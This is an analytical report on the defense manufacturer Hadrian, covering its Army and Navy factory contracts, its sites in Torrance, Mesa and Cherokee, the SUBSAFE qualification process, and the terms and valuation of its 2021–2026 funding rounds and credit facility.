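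**The US Army** awarded Hadrian a contract in March 2026 for the first phase of an automated manufacturing project at Red River Army Depot in Texarkana, Texas. The factory is to make components for weapon systems, including small drones. The first award was $39.2 million, out of a possible $80 million, and the work is due to finish by March 16, 2027, according to the U.S. Army's *Army accelerates advanced manufacturing with contracting award at Red River* (2026). The price is fixed, so Hadrian generally has to absorb any cost overruns.

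The contract record in HigherGov's *W911RQ26CA011* (2026) shows that the Army advertised the work online and received one bid, so it had no competing offer to compare with Hadrian's price. The record also labels the contract "Data Rights and Intellectual Property". The Army may be paying partly for the right to use Hadrian's designs or software, which would matter if it wanted to run the factory without Hadrian.

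### A factory for any part, or a line for one

A factory that takes orders from many customers has to repeat its preparation for every new drawing, and its robots have to handle parts of many shapes. On a line that makes one product, engineers only have to solve those problems once. For a bracket, for example, they can build a gripper that fits only that part, clamps that support it where it bends, and a gauge that checks its bore in seconds instead of sending every piece to a coordinate measuring machine.

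Such careful engineering is worthwhile only at high volume. A thousand hours of engineering would add a minute and a half per bracket in a run of 40,000, but 25 hours per bracket in a run of 40.

Power told Rudansky and colleagues in August 2024 that with a facility for one product "you just don't have to deal with the variability", and that such a line could run day and night without people. Hadrian was already working on such lines with the Defense Department and a couple of customers. Power is right that single-product lines are much easier to automate, and carmakers have used dedicated machining lines for decades. That history makes it harder to accept Power's claim that Hadrian was probably the only US company able to build a fully unattended line.

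The drawback of a dedicated line is that each part costs more when orders fall. Suppose each THAAD interceptor needs ten of a certain fitting, and a dedicated line costs $1 million a year to own and run, plus $100 per fitting for metal and other expenses. At 400 interceptors a year, each fitting costs $350, but at 96 it costs about $1,142. A flexible factory makes the same fitting for $600 at any volume because it can also use its machines for other work. Only the interceptor rates in this example are real.

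| Interceptors a year | Fittings a year | Cost per fitting, dedicated line | Cost per fitting, flexible factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4,000 | $350 | $600 |
| 200 | 2,000 | $600 | $600 |
| 96 | 960 | $1,142 | $600 |

The dedicated line is far cheaper than the flexible factory at 400 interceptors a year, but it costs nearly twice as much at 96. If Hadrian owned the line and charged $400 a fitting, it would make $200,000 a year at the higher rate and lose about $712,000 at the lower one. A guaranteed minimum order would move that loss to the customer, but it would not make the line useful for anything else.

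This is why the Pentagon's long agreements with Lockheed matter to a company like Hadrian. Lockheed expects the PAC-3 agreement to encourage suppliers to invest by making demand more predictable. A flexible factory depends less on that predictability, because it can make parts for another missile program if one ends. Flexibility offers less protection when overall defense spending falls, because most of the factory's customers may cut their orders at once.

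Hadrian seems to want some of both dedicated and flexible production. The planned Lockheed cell is to make a variety of parts for four weapons, so it is dedicated to one customer but not to one product. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the Mesa factory would make parts to order for various defense customers. Power told Axios in August 2026 that Hadrian led in "highly automated, design-agnostic factories", meaning ones that can switch from one design to another. If Hadrian builds its dedicated lines from standard machines and robots, it can reuse much of the equipment when a program ends. It would still have to write off the special grippers, gauges and fixtures, and using fewer of them would reduce the gain from making only one product.

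### Why prime contractors switch slowly

A new supplier first has to qualify with a prime contractor by showing that its quality system and parts meet the customer's requirements, so a cheaper quote is often not enough to win work. Moving a part to a new site normally requires at least a partial first article inspection under AS9102. For a part whose failure could bring down an aircraft, the customer may also test samples to destruction and approve every step of the process, and the supplier may then need permission to change a step.

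Such rules could cause difficulty for Hadrian. Power told Rudansky and colleagues that its software engineers changed the operations team's workflow "every second day". Customers are unlikely to mind a clearer checklist, but a new cutting program for an approved part might require another inspection.

Weapons also stay in production for a long time. The F-16 dates from the 1970s, and a shop that has made one of its fittings for 20 years has probably fixed many problems that were never recorded on the drawing. A new supplier may have to discover them again.

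A late part can also cost a buyer more than a lower price saves. Suppose Hadrian offered to make the THAAD fitting for $150 less than the current supplier, saving $600,000 a year on 4,000 fittings. If interceptors sold for $10 million each and a missing fitting delayed a month's output by a month, about $333 million of finished work would be waiting. Interest at 6% a year would come to about $1.7 million, nearly three years of savings, before any penalties. A careful buyer might keep the old supplier and give Hadrian a small share of the orders until it had proved itself, though this means paying to qualify and manage two suppliers.

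Prime contractors have more reason to switch when the old supplier is closing or already late. Their suppliers delivered on time only 60% of the time and ran three to five months late on average, according to TBPN Digest's *Hadrian raises $260M led by Founders Fund and Lux Capital* (2025), a summary of an interview with Power. Those figures come from a competitor of the suppliers, but they help explain why the primes might take a chance on a young company. Power had expected Hadrian to need until the end of 2024 to be ready for the primes, and said that their interest picked up around August 2023. Once Hadrian has qualified, slow switching helps it, because the next challenger faces the same obstacles.

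### What else a buyer can do

Customers can also buy from established suppliers. Kaman, founded in 1945, had revenue of $775 million in 2023, about 250 times Hadrian's that year, and its customers included Lockheed and the US military. Consolidated Precision Products makes castings for the F-35 at some of its 19 facilities worldwide. These companies already have approved processes and long records with their customers, which Hadrian has to build up. But a supplier's long record is little help to a customer with urgent work if the supplier has no free machines.

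Some large suppliers also own the designs they sell. TransDigm, whose annual revenue was $8.6 billion as of October 2025, drew criticism in 2019 for a 9,400% profit margin on products such as metal pins. A buyer can't have Hadrian make such a part without the right to use the design. When the buyer owns the drawing, it can get quotes from several shops, so Hadrian has much less power to raise prices than TransDigm does.

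Online marketplaces are stronger in prototypes and small batches. Xometry takes orders and passes them to a network of about 10,000 manufacturers. Its revenue was $162.6 million in the second quarter of 2025, up 23% from a year earlier. The Japanese supplier MISUMI bought Xometry's smaller rival Fictiv for $350 million in April 2025. A marketplace can find an available machine without building a factory, but it has less control over quality and delivery because other companies make the parts. Atlas competes most directly with these businesses and has the same weakness, although Hadrian can offer to take over production later.

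Finally, a buyer can do more of its own manufacturing. In January 2025, Anduril announced Arsenal-1, a plant of about 5 million square feet near Columbus, Ohio, where it planned to start production in 2026. The plant gives Anduril control over its schedule and keeps what it learns in-house, but Anduril has to pay for the space whether or not its drones and missiles sell. Anduril may also need more outside parts as its output rises, so Arsenal-1 could both compete with Hadrian and bring it work. Besides the planned Hadrian cell, Lockheed is set to work with General Motors on weapons production, according to a 2026 Axios headline.

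## Which factories has Hadrian opened, and what do they produce so far?

Hadrian has four sites. A factory in Torrance and a newer one in Mesa, Arizona, make parts for customers, and a second building in Torrance is for research. The fourth, in Cherokee, Alabama, is more than three times as big as the others combined and is meant to make submarine parts for the Navy. It opened with a ceremony in March 2026, but by late November Hadrian did not appear to have reported any finished parts from it.

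| Site | Floor area (square feet) | Reported cost | Purpose | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory 2, Torrance (2022) | 100,000 | Not disclosed | Precision parts to order | In production |
| Factory X, Torrance (2025) | Roughly 200,000 (estimate) | Not disclosed | Research and development | In use |
| Factory 3, Mesa (announced 2025) | 290,000 | $200 million | Aerospace and defense parts and systems | In production since at least January 2026 |
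| Factory 4, Cherokee (2026) | 2.2 million | $360 million for a production facility, within a $2.4 billion program | Submarine parts and assemblies | Fitting out and hiring |

Hadrian's first shop was in Hawthorne, near Torrance, which is presumably why the factory numbering starts at 2. Hadrian's website doesn't list Hawthorne among its factories. The size of Factory X is estimated by subtracting the 390,000 square feet of Factories 2 and 3 from the total for the company's first three listed sites, about 600,000 square feet.

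A factory may be called "open" when it holds a ribbon-cutting, when it makes its first parts, when a customer qualifies those parts, or finally when it reaches full-rate production, making qualified parts at its planned volume. A company can hold a ribbon-cutting in an empty building. Hadrian's Mesa factory was already making parts at its ribbon-cutting, but the Cherokee ceremony took place almost six months before local media reported the factory's first round of hiring.

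### Torrance and Mesa

Nearly all the performance claims about Hadrian, including the figure of 10,000 unique parts a month, come from Factory 2. Its revenue grew tenfold in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's summary of a July 2025 interview with Power, so the company needed more room. Engineers develop new manufacturing methods at Factory X and test them there before other sites adopt them.

Hadrian announced the Mesa factory in July 2025 and held the ribbon-cutting on January 29, 2026. Arizona Commerce Authority's *Hadrian Celebrates Ribbon Cutting Of Factory 3 Facility In Mesa* (2026) describes a site "already in production" that would bring more than 350 jobs in early 2026. The building also contains a software hub. Its floor area is about three times that of Factory 2, not four times as Power suggested in the interview.

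Hadrian has not disclosed how many machines its Mesa factory has or how many parts it ships. Some work may have started slowly, because parts that moved from Torrance would normally have needed a new inspection first. In August 2026 Hadrian was still advertising for second-shift technicians in Mesa, so the factory was probably not yet at full volume.

### Did Hadrian keep its July 2025 promises?

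When Hadrian announced Mesa, it planned to have both Mesa and a new 400,000-square-foot headquarters fully operational by January 2026, though it had only just begun looking for the headquarters building. It also planned to "announce and scale" four to five more facilities within a year.

| Promise | Made | Due | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa fully operational | July 2025 | January 2026 | Making parts on time; full volume unconfirmed |
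| Headquarters fully operational | July 2025 | January 2026 | Missed; still at the planning stage in August 2026 |
| Four to five more facilities | July 2025 | July 2026 | Four announced, one opened, none known to be at full rate |
| Army factory in Texas | March 2026 | March 2027 | Not yet due |
| First deliveries from Cherokee | March 2026 | March 2027 | Not yet due |
| Cherokee's first phase at full rate | March 2026 | About March 2028 | Not yet due |

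The four announced facilities are Cherokee, two more plants for the Navy, and the factory at Red River Army Depot. The Army factory is the smallest commitment, since the U.S. Army has awarded $39.2 million for it so far. The production cell planned for a Lockheed Martin missile plant is too small to count as a facility. 256 Today's *Inside Hadrian's $2.4 billion Factory 4*, from March 2026, describes that cell as already operating, three months after Hadrian and Lockheed signed their memorandum.

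Hadrian did roughly what it promised on announcements but much less on scaling. In August 2026, 256 Today's *Hadrian raises $1.37 billion to expand automated defense manufacturing* still listed four operating facilities, including Cherokee. That record is not bad for a young company, and Mesa started cutting metal quickly, within about six months. But the headquarters deadline was never realistic, and Hadrian's dates are better read as targets.

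### Why is a factory hard to copy?

Power predicted that about 30% of what worked in Torrance would fail at the next site because people do some steps by hand that the software doesn't record.

Suppose a technician in Torrance always lets the satellite maker's brackets cool before measuring them, but the written procedure omits this step. A new technician in Mesa follows the procedure and measures each bracket straight from the machine. If the brackets are 5 degrees too warm, each bore measures 2.3 microns too wide. A bore of 19.988 millimeters, which is too small, measures just over 19.990 and passes. The customer discovers the mistake when the bearing doesn't fit.

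A failure rate of 30% is worse than it sounds because every order goes through many steps. If an order needs ten steps, and 30% of steps go wrong at the new site, the share of orders that avoid trouble is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. Engineers would have to get the share of bad steps down to 1% before nine orders in ten went through cleanly. The people best able to find these faults are also the ones who know the old factory, and Torrance still needs them.

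Intel had similar trouble when it moved chip production between plants, and adopted a policy called Copy Exactly. A new plant uses the same equipment, settings and materials as the old one, and engineers delay improvements until its results match. Hadrian can do some of this with matching machines and shared software. It has not said whether Power's forecast came true in Mesa. Scrap rates and delivery times for the same parts at both sites would show how closely their performance matches.

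Cherokee is hardly a copy. Its robots will weld, assemble and test parts as well as machine them, according to Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026). Torrance's scheduling and record-keeping software should carry over, but experience milling aluminum brackets is little help with welding thick steel. Power's 30% forecast was for repeating familiar work, so it is probably too low for Cherokee.

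### From railcars to submarines

Factory 4 is in the Barton Riverfront Industrial Park, near the town of Cherokee in northwest Alabama. The surrounding area is called the Shoals, after the city of Muscle Shoals, and news reports use all of these place names for the same plant.

The building was once the country's largest railcar factory. Business Alabama's *Hadrian opens new Navy submarine facility in the Shoals* lists its occupants as National Alabama, Navistar and FreightCar America, which left in January 2021 and moved production to Mexico. The investment firm AE Industrial Partners announced in January 2024 that an affiliate had bought the plant (Delinski, 2026, *Hadrian, Navy partnering on project*). Business Alabama dates the purchase to January 2026, which is probably an error. Robert Aderholt, the local congressman, thanked an AE company for "providing the facility", so Hadrian may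 be renting it.

An empty railcar works suits a company that wants to move quickly, because the building already exists and was designed for large, heavy steel objects. Aderholt also pointed to competitively priced electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, and to water access from the Tennessee River. Barges can carry assemblies that are too big for a truck. Local officials are working with the utility on a river port for the site, according to Franklin County Times' *Hadrian plant is 'game changer' for Alabama* (2026).

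Hadrian and the Navy have not published a list of the parts. Hadrian (2026) describes them as components, assemblies and finished products that the industry has identified as the biggest causes of delay in building submarines. The Navy wants one Columbia-class and 2.33 Virginia-class submarines a year but is well short of that.

Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher, who is in charge of the Navy's submarine programs, said a Virginia-class submarine with extra payload space takes about 18 million hours of work to build, and a Columbia takes 34 million. A slightly lower target of two of these Virginias and one Columbia a year would take 70 million hours annually.

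In Alabama, 1,000 people working 2,000 hours each would supply 2 million hours, or about 3% of that total. Power wants such factories to be five to ten times more productive than existing ones. If Cherokee managed that, it could replace 10 to 20 million hours of ordinary labor, or 14-29% of the total. These percentages are rough because Gaucher's figures may leave out work that outside suppliers already do. A part that arrives on time can also be worth more to a shipyard than the hours it took to make, since a late part may delay a whole section of a submarine.

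The Navy calls its approach distributed shipbuilding. It hopes that making parts in Alabama will free the shipyards in Connecticut, Rhode Island and Virginia to concentrate on the large sections, or modules, that make up a submarine.

### What does the $2.4 billion pay for?

The Navy has committed $900 million, and Hadrian is to provide more than $1.5 billion of private capital. Hadrian's announcement called Cherokee a $2.4 billion facility, and much local coverage repeated this. Defense One instead reports that the $2.4 billion is for three facilities, of which Cherokee is the first. Defense Daily's *Hadrian Launches AI-Powered Maritime Industrial Base Factory, Starts With Sub Focus*, which followed a briefing by Power, describes the deal the same way.

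The figure for Cherokee alone may be much lower, since local reports put the cost of the production facility there at $360 million. At Mesa's cost of about $690 per square foot, that would fit out about 520,000 square feet, less than a quarter of the Cherokee building. It would cover even less if equipment for submarine parts costs more per square foot than Mesa's. The $360 million therefore probably covers a first phase.

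According to Defense One, the Navy's contract supports "non-recurring engineering" at the three facilities, meaning one-time work such as designing and testing a production process and making its tooling. The term excludes the cost of each part, so the Navy, or the shipyards it pays, will presumably have to buy the parts separately.

One of the other two plants, which Hadrian calls a Foundry of the Future, will make castings by pouring molten metal into molds and forgings by pressing hot metal into shape. Many large submarine parts start as castings or forgings, and a shortage of castings could leave Cherokee's machines with nothing to cut. The third plant will handle other critical materials. In March 2026, company officials promised details of both plants within months. Navy Secretary John Phelan acknowledged talks about putting further plants in the same industrial park, but Hadrian does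 not appear to have announced a location for either by late November. Power told reporters that the Navy's plans would need five such plants, and that Cherokee might later make drones and munitions too.

### Who pays first, and what does the Navy get?

In a ribbon-cutting speech published by the U.S. Navy, Phelan said that Hadrian's $1.5 billion "comes in first". The Navy's money follows as the factory demonstrates results. Phelan said this gives the Navy "downside protection and upside participation".

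The real milestones are not public, but a hypothetical example shows how the protection works. Suppose the Navy divides its $900 million into three equal payments, due when the first parts qualify, when low-rate production begins and when the plant reaches full rate. If the project collapses after the first payment, the Navy loses $300 million and the private investors lose much more. Under a traditional cost-plus contract, the government reimburses a company's costs and adds a fee, so it might have paid nearly all of the project's costs by that point.

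What the Navy gets if the plant succeeds is also unclear. "Upside participation" could mean shares in Hadrian, a portion of the plant's profits, or lower prices as output rises. If the plant fails, the Navy might just stop paying, or it might have a claim on the machines. The difference matters because a half-finished plant with specialized equipment would be worth little to anyone but the Navy. No contract term can recover lost time, so if the Navy relies on Cherokee for a part and the plant is two years late, the submarines may be late too.

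Hadrian also did not have $1.5 billion at the time of the ceremony. It had raised $625 million since its founding, according to 256 Today, and had already spent some of that on other factories. The $1.37 billion it raised in August 2026 made the promise much more credible, though that money has to fund Hadrian's other projects as well as Cherokee.

### The route to full-rate production

The U.S. Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026) estimates that reaching full-rate production will take 18 to 24 months from the project's "initiation". In that time, Hadrian has to install the equipment, qualify the parts, satisfy the Navy's submarine safety program (SUBSAFE) and complete low-rate production.

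A new factory first has to install its equipment. Large machine tools often take months to arrive and need their own foundations, and technicians have to level and calibrate each one. The factory then makes trial parts, which the customer measures and tests. If a part fails, engineers change the process and try again.

SUBSAFE makes this stage stricter than it is for most aerospace parts. The Navy created the program in 1963, after the submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people on board. The rules cover parts that keep seawater out and parts that a submarine needs to recover from flooding. The Navy has since lost one submarine, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified.

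SUBSAFE requires manufacturers to make sound parts and to prove that they are sound. At a depth of 300 meters, for example, seawater pushes on a closed valve in a pipe 20 centimeters across with a force of nearly ten tonnes. To supply the valve's body, a manufacturer would typically have to show which batch of metal it came from, how that batch did in strength tests, who or what made each weld, and what the inspections found. If one of those records is missing, the shipyard can't use the part, even if the plant made it well, because nobody can prove that it is sound.

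Hadrian's software could be an advantage here because a welding robot can record the current and speed of every weld, whereas a person has to fill in a form. Power said Hadrian would adapt Opus to the SUBSAFE rules. However, changing an approved welding process can mean qualifying it again, so engineers in Alabama will probably have to leave a working process alone much more often than those in Torrance do.

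Low-rate production then shows whether the plant can make good parts consistently, since one good valve body proves little about the next hundred. If the plant has to deliver 50 a month and 20% fail inspection, it must start about 63. At a 2% failure rate, it must start only 51 or 52. Finding and fixing the cause of those failures is much cheaper at ten a month than at 50.

### When should Cherokee reach full rate?

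The Navy did not define "initiation", but Hadrian promised to bring the first phase to full rate within 24 months of the contract award. The award date does not appear to be public. The Navy's money comes from a law that President Trump signed in July 2025, so the award presumably came between then and the ribbon-cutting. That would put Hadrian's deadline between July 2027 and March 2028. Power told reporters in March 2026 that the plant would reach full capacity in two years, which suggests the later date.

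Even March 2028 looks tight for reaching full rate. Suppose that from September 2026, when hiring had just begun, the plant needs six months to install its first equipment, six to qualify parts and six for low-rate production. It would then reach full rate in March 2028, and one failed test could delay that until the summer. Hadrian can save some time by qualifying simple parts while still installing machines for harder ones. It may have to do that anyway, because Power expected the first deliveries by about March 2027.

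Hadrian expects to reach full-rate production in less time than Anduril expects to need to start similar work. American Machinist's *Anduril's Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026) describes a $3.7 billion plant in Baltimore, announced in October 2026, that will make torpedo tubes and other complex parts for Virginia-class submarines. Production there will start in 2030. Anduril's job may be harder because it eventually plans to make hull sections as well, and Hadrian had a building ready.

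### Hiring and output so far

In September 2026, 256 Today reported that Hadrian had begun hiring in Alabama, starting with senior managers and engineers. The company aimed to employ over 100 people there by the end of 2026 and 900 by the end of 2029.

These targets suggest that the full-rate date covers only part of the plant. To grow from 100 employees to 900 in three years, Hadrian must add about 22 a month. At that rate, it would have around 430 in March 2028, less than half the final number. This fits Hadrian's 24-month promise, which applied to the first phase. The company had yet to build other parts of the facility.

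The local development authority expects the Cherokee factory to eventually employ 888 people and thinks the number could pass 1,000 before the first phase is complete, while the Navy estimates up to 1,000. Cherokee has only about 1,000 residents, so most workers will have to come from elsewhere in the region. Many people in the town already drive to Decatur or Huntsville for work, and some of them may want a job closer to home. But if Hadrian is as selective as it was with technicians in 2025, filling 800 jobs would require about 16,000 applications.

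Hadrian is trying to attract more job candidates. At Factory 4 on November 18, it announced a three-year partnership with the University of Alabama and Auburn University (Blevins, 2026, *Hadrian partners with Alabama, Auburn on 3-year Iron Bowl initiative*). From 2027, students will visit factories and learn from Hadrian's staff, and the company will help develop engineering courses. The partnership may produce engineers by the end of the decade, but it won't do much to staff the plant in its first two years.

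The announcement came eight months after the ribbon-cutting. Hadrian had not disclosed how many people worked at Cherokee by then, how many machines it had installed, or whether any part had begun qualification. The first major check on the schedule will come in March 2027, when the plant should be delivering parts. The Army's factory in Texas is due the same month.

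## How did Hadrian raise more than $1 billion, and on what terms?

In August 2026, Hadrian raised $1.37 billion by selling new shares in a deal that valued the company at $7.87 billion. That valuation is more than 250 times the revenue it expected for 2024, the latest year for which a figure is known. A week later, it arranged to borrow up to $360 million from banks. Most of the other terms are private, including the interest rate on the loans and any special rights that came with the shares.

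| Announced | Round | Amount | Led by | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Seed | $9.5 million | Founders Fund, Lux Capital | Not disclosed |
| March 2022 | Series A | $90 million | Lux Capital, Andreessen Horowitz | Not disclosed |
| February 2024 | Series B | $117 million, including some debt | Construct Capital | About $500 million (estimate) |
| July 2025 | Series C | $260 million, probably including a $150 million loan | Founders Fund, Lux Capital | Not disclosed |
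| January 2026 | Unnamed | Not disclosed; perhaps $150 million | Accounts advised by T. Rowe Price | $1.6 billion |
| August 2026 | Series D | $1.37 billion | JPMorganChase and five co-leads | $7.87 billion |

Most details up to 2025 come from Rudansky and colleagues. The Series D figures come from WSGR, the law firm that advised Hadrian on the round.

The amounts for 2021 are the least certain. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Hadrian Raise?* lists a separate $36 million that year, and Amore's *Hadrian Raises $36 Million to Make Autonomous Aerospace Factories* cites a regulatory filing that shows $36.4 million from 28 investors. This money may have been an early part of the Series A.

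### Was the January 2026 round worth $1.6 billion?

Hadrian was valued at $1.6 billion. Hadrian (2026) did not say how much it had raised, but Parsers VC's *Hadrian Secures $1.6 Billion* reported the valuation as new funding.

The true amount may be about $150 million. Fundbat, a website that tracks startup funding, lists $131 million in December 2025 and $18 million in January 2026. Adding that $149 million to the earlier rounds in the table gives $625.5 million, which matches the total that 256 Today reported in March. But adding the Morgan Stanley loan instead would give almost the same total, so the match is weak support for the estimate.

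### Did the $260 million include a loan?

Sources disagree about whether the $260 million Hadrian raised in July 2025 includes a loan. The company announced "$260 million in new capital", then said that the raise included $260 million of Series C financing and a loan facility arranged by Morgan Stanley, which is ambiguous. TBPN Digest calls the loan additional, whereas Chowdhry's *Hadrian* (2025), a news report, counts it as part of the $260 million.

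The $260 million round probably included the loan. Rudansky and colleagues put the equity at $110 million and the loan at $150 million, which add up to $260 million. ZoomInfo lists a $110 million round in 2025 as well as the $260 million one, so it probably counts the $110 million twice.

Other defense startups also include credit in their headline figures. The missile maker Castelion combined $800 million of equity with a $250 million credit line in its Series C, according to Orrick's *Castelion Raises $1B Series C to Scale Production of Low-Cost Hypersonic Weapons* (2026). The $1.37 billion Hadrian raised in August 2026 was all equity.

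### What does a $7.87 billion valuation mean?

Axios reported that the $7.87 billion was a post-money valuation, meaning that it includes the new cash. Without that cash, the investors had priced Hadrian at $6.5 billion. Their share of the company is

1.37 ÷ 7.87 ≈ 17.4%

Someone who owned 10% of Hadrian before the deal would own about 8.3% afterward. The stake would still be worth $650 million, because the company would have more cash.

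The Next Web's *A defence startup that builds AI factories just raised $1.37bn* (2026) reports that Hadrian's valuation rose almost fivefold in seven months, but that increase includes the new investors' cash. If the January valuation was also post-money, the value of the existing business rose about fourfold, from $1.6 billion to $6.5 billion. Hadrian had won its Navy and Army agreements during those months, but investors were also paying more for defense startups in general. Defense startups raised a record total of about $35 billion in the first half of 2026.

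Hadrian's valuation was still rising quickly near the end of the fundraising. Bloomberg reported in June that the company was in talks to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $7.5 billion, according to *Hadrian $7.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). A Hadrian spokesperson called the information "inaccurate". Hadrian eventually raised more than $1 billion at a valuation above $7.5 billion.

A headline valuation is also calculated as if every share were worth the same, which is often wrong for a startup. Investors usually buy preferred shares, which can entitle them to get their money back before other shareholders are paid. If the Series D investors have the first claim and another company buys Hadrian for $2 billion, they could take back their $1.37 billion and leave $630 million for everyone else. Their 17.4% stake would otherwise be worth only $348 million. Hadrian has not disclosed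 whether the Series D investors have this right. If they do, the ordinary shares that startup employees typically receive are worth less than the August price.

### How does the price compare with revenue?

Hadrian's revenue was $3 million in 2023, and the company expected about $30 million in 2024. In July 2025, Power told Breaking Defense that 2024 revenue had met the company's projections, but he would not give the figure. He expected revenue to "aggressively grow" in 2025, though perhaps not tenfold again. Hadrian does not appear to have published revenue for 2025 or 2026.

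Hadrian's staff size gives a rough estimate of its revenue. The Next Web reports that Power plans to nearly triple the workforce to 2,000 within a year, so Hadrian probably had about 700 employees in August 2026. At the machine-shop average of $205,000 in revenue per employee, it would bring in about $144 million a year. The true figure could be lower, because some employees are preparing factories that don't yet sell anything, or higher if the automation works as well as Hadrian says.

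The $6.5 billion price is about 217 times the expected 2024 revenue and 45 times this guess for 2026 revenue. Rudansky and colleagues report that TransDigm and HEICO, two of the most profitable listed parts makers, traded at 10 to 12 times revenue in mid-2025. Proto Labs, which makes prototypes and small batches, traded at about twice revenue, and Kaman's buyer paid 2.3 times revenue.

Profit margins explain most of that gap. These companies tend to trade at around 20 times EBITDA, which is profit before interest, taxes and the declining value of equipment and other assets. At that multiple, a company that earns 40 cents of EBITDA per dollar of revenue is worth eight times its revenue, while one that earns 10 cents is worth twice its revenue.

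Investors also expect their shares to gain value. If the Series D investors want a return of 20% a year for five years, Hadrian has to be worth about $19.6 billion in 2031, even if it issues no more shares. The table shows what that would take if Hadrian is valued at 20 times EBITDA, ignoring debt and spare cash in 2031.

| EBITDA margin | Revenue that would justify $6.5 billion today | Revenue needed in 2031 | Average yearly growth from 2024 |
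|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, like an ordinary machine shop | $3.3 billion | $9.8 billion | 129% |
| 25% | $1.3 billion | $3.9 billion | 101% |
| 40%, like the best listed parts makers | $0.8 billion | $2.4 billion | 88% |

With an ordinary shop's margin, Hadrian would need more revenue than TransDigm had in 2025. With an excellent margin, it would still have to nearly double its revenue every year for seven years. Doubling from $1 billion will be much harder than growing tenfold from $3 million was, because it will take several more factories.

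High margins may be difficult too. Unlike TransDigm, Hadrian mostly makes parts that its customers designed, so its margin has to come from lower costs, and any saving it passes on to customers leaves less for shareholders. In the earlier example, a part costs an ordinary shop $100 to make and Hadrian $61. The ordinary shop, with a 10% margin, charges $111. If Hadrian also charges $111, its margin is 45%. At $80 its margin is 24%, and at half the shop's price it loses money on every part.

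EBITDA also overstates the profitability of a company with so much equipment, because it excludes depreciation. If Hadrian owned $1 billion of machines that lasted ten years, EBITDA would exclude $100 million of depreciation a year.

### Why would anyone pay this much?

Power has said since at least 2024 that Hadrian will either become enormous or fail. In an interview that March, quoted by Rudansky and colleagues, he said "There's no halfway mark" and compared success to becoming as big as Tesla.

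Some investors may think Hadrian will probably fail and still find the price reasonable. Suppose they think it has a 20% chance of being worth $100 billion in ten years and will otherwise be worth nothing. The average outcome is $20 billion, which is worth about $7.7 billion today if discounted at 10% a year. That is close to the valuation at which they invested.

The result depends heavily on the guesses, though. With a 10% chance of success, the company would be worth only $3.9 billion. The successful case also assumes a value of $100 billion, more than twice what HEICO or the manufacturing group AMETEK was worth in October 2025, so Hadrian would have to become much more than a good parts supplier.

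### Who are the main investors?

JPMorganChase was the anchor co-lead of the Series D, investing through its Security and Resiliency Initiative. The bank's share of Hadrian is not public. Washington Technology's *Hadrian fetches $1.37B to add more automation-intensive factories* describes the initiative as a $1.5 trillion funding program, but most of that is lending and other financing for clients over ten years. The bank set aside up to $10 billion to buy stakes in companies when it announced the program in October 2025. The same investment group co-led Castelion's equity round two weeks after Hadrian's announcement.

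The other co-leads were WCM Investment Management, Washington Harbour Partners, Valor Equity Partners, 137 Ventures and Baillie Gifford. Apollo's funds and CapitalG also took part. Large, mainstream investors like these bring credibility as well as money, but their participation is weak evidence about the factories because they can afford to lose an investment of this size.

RTX, which is also a customer, invested in the Series B through its venture arm, according to Cooley's *Hadrian Automation Announces $117 Million Series B* (2024). The investment may have given RTX a closer look at a new supplier, and it lets RTX share in the gains if Hadrian succeeds. Other prime contractors might hesitate to send sensitive designs to a company that a competitor partly owns, although Lockheed Martin has signed an agreement with Hadrian. The size of RTX's stake is unknown, and the announcements of later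 rounds don't mention RTX.

**1789 Capital**, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, first invested in Hadrian in the 2025 Series C. It invested again in January 2026 and had what Hadrian called "major participation" in the Series D. A spokesperson told ProPublica that the firm held a "minority stake", but the firm has not disclosed the size of the stake.

The firm's usual investments, which typically ranged from $5 million to $50 million according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump-linked venture fund 1789 Capital tops US$1 billion in assets* (2025), offer a rough guide. At the Series D price, $50 million would buy 0.6% of Hadrian and $200 million would buy 2.5%. Money invested earlier bought a larger share. If the $1.6 billion valuation was post-money, a $10 million investment in January would have been worth about $40 million by August. The firm's connection to the president's family matters mainly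 because Hadrian is seeking a government loan.

### Why borrow to build factories?

Power told Rudansky and colleagues in 2024 that Hadrian would need billions of dollars for buildings and equipment, and that the returns on that spending alone were too low for venture investors. Hadrian therefore uses equity to pay for staff and product development and debt to pay for machines, TBPN Digest reported in 2025.

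Borrowing can raise shareholders' returns. The Mesa factory cost about $200 million, and Morgan Stanley offered $150 million toward it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the factory earns $30 million a year and the loan carries 9% annual interest. If shareholders paid for the whole factory, they would earn 15% a year. With the loan, they would put in only $50 million and keep $16.5 million a year after interest, a return of 33%.

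But debt makes a bad year worse. If the factory earns only $10 million, shareholders who paid for the whole factory still make 5%. With the loan, Hadrian owes $13.5 million in interest, so it has to find another $3.5 million elsewhere before repaying any of the loan.

A lender earns no extra interest if the factory does very well, so it worries mostly about failure. If Mesa closed and the bank recovered only $80 million, the bank would lose $70 million, more than five years of interest. Lenders therefore look for customers with firm orders, equipment they can resell, and plenty of shareholders' money to absorb the first losses. A standard milling machine is good security because another shop can use it. A gripper made for one missile fitting is nearly worthless as security, as is a long supply contract that doesn't oblige the customer to buy anything.

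Power compares factories with solar power, which lenders also had to learn how to finance. In Sourcery's *Hadrian Raises $260M Series C*, he notes that Hadrian's finance chief came from the solar company SolarCity. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a factory's income is harder to predict. A solar installation often has a customer who has agreed to buy its power for 20 years, and sunshine is fairly predictable over a year. A parts factory can lose its orders when a weapons program ends, or struggle to make good parts. A factory dedicated to one customer, with a guaranteed minimum payment, would be much closer to the solar model.

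In August 2026, Hadrian arranged a $360 million revolving credit facility, which lets it borrow up to the limit, repay and borrow again. Hadrian (2026) said it would use the facility to invest in machinery and other manufacturing infrastructure. Morgan Stanley led the group of banks, which also includes J.P. Morgan, Western Alliance and HSBC, according to *Defense Manufacturer Secures $360M to Support Mesa Factory Growth*. The facility closed a week after the Series D announcement, and the new equity probably made the banks more comfortable lending.

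Hadrian has not disclosed how much it has drawn, what it pays in interest, when it must repay, or which assets the banks could seize. The repayment date matters because revolving facilities often last only three to five years. A factory may take longer than that to pay for itself, so Hadrian might need to refinance at a bad time.

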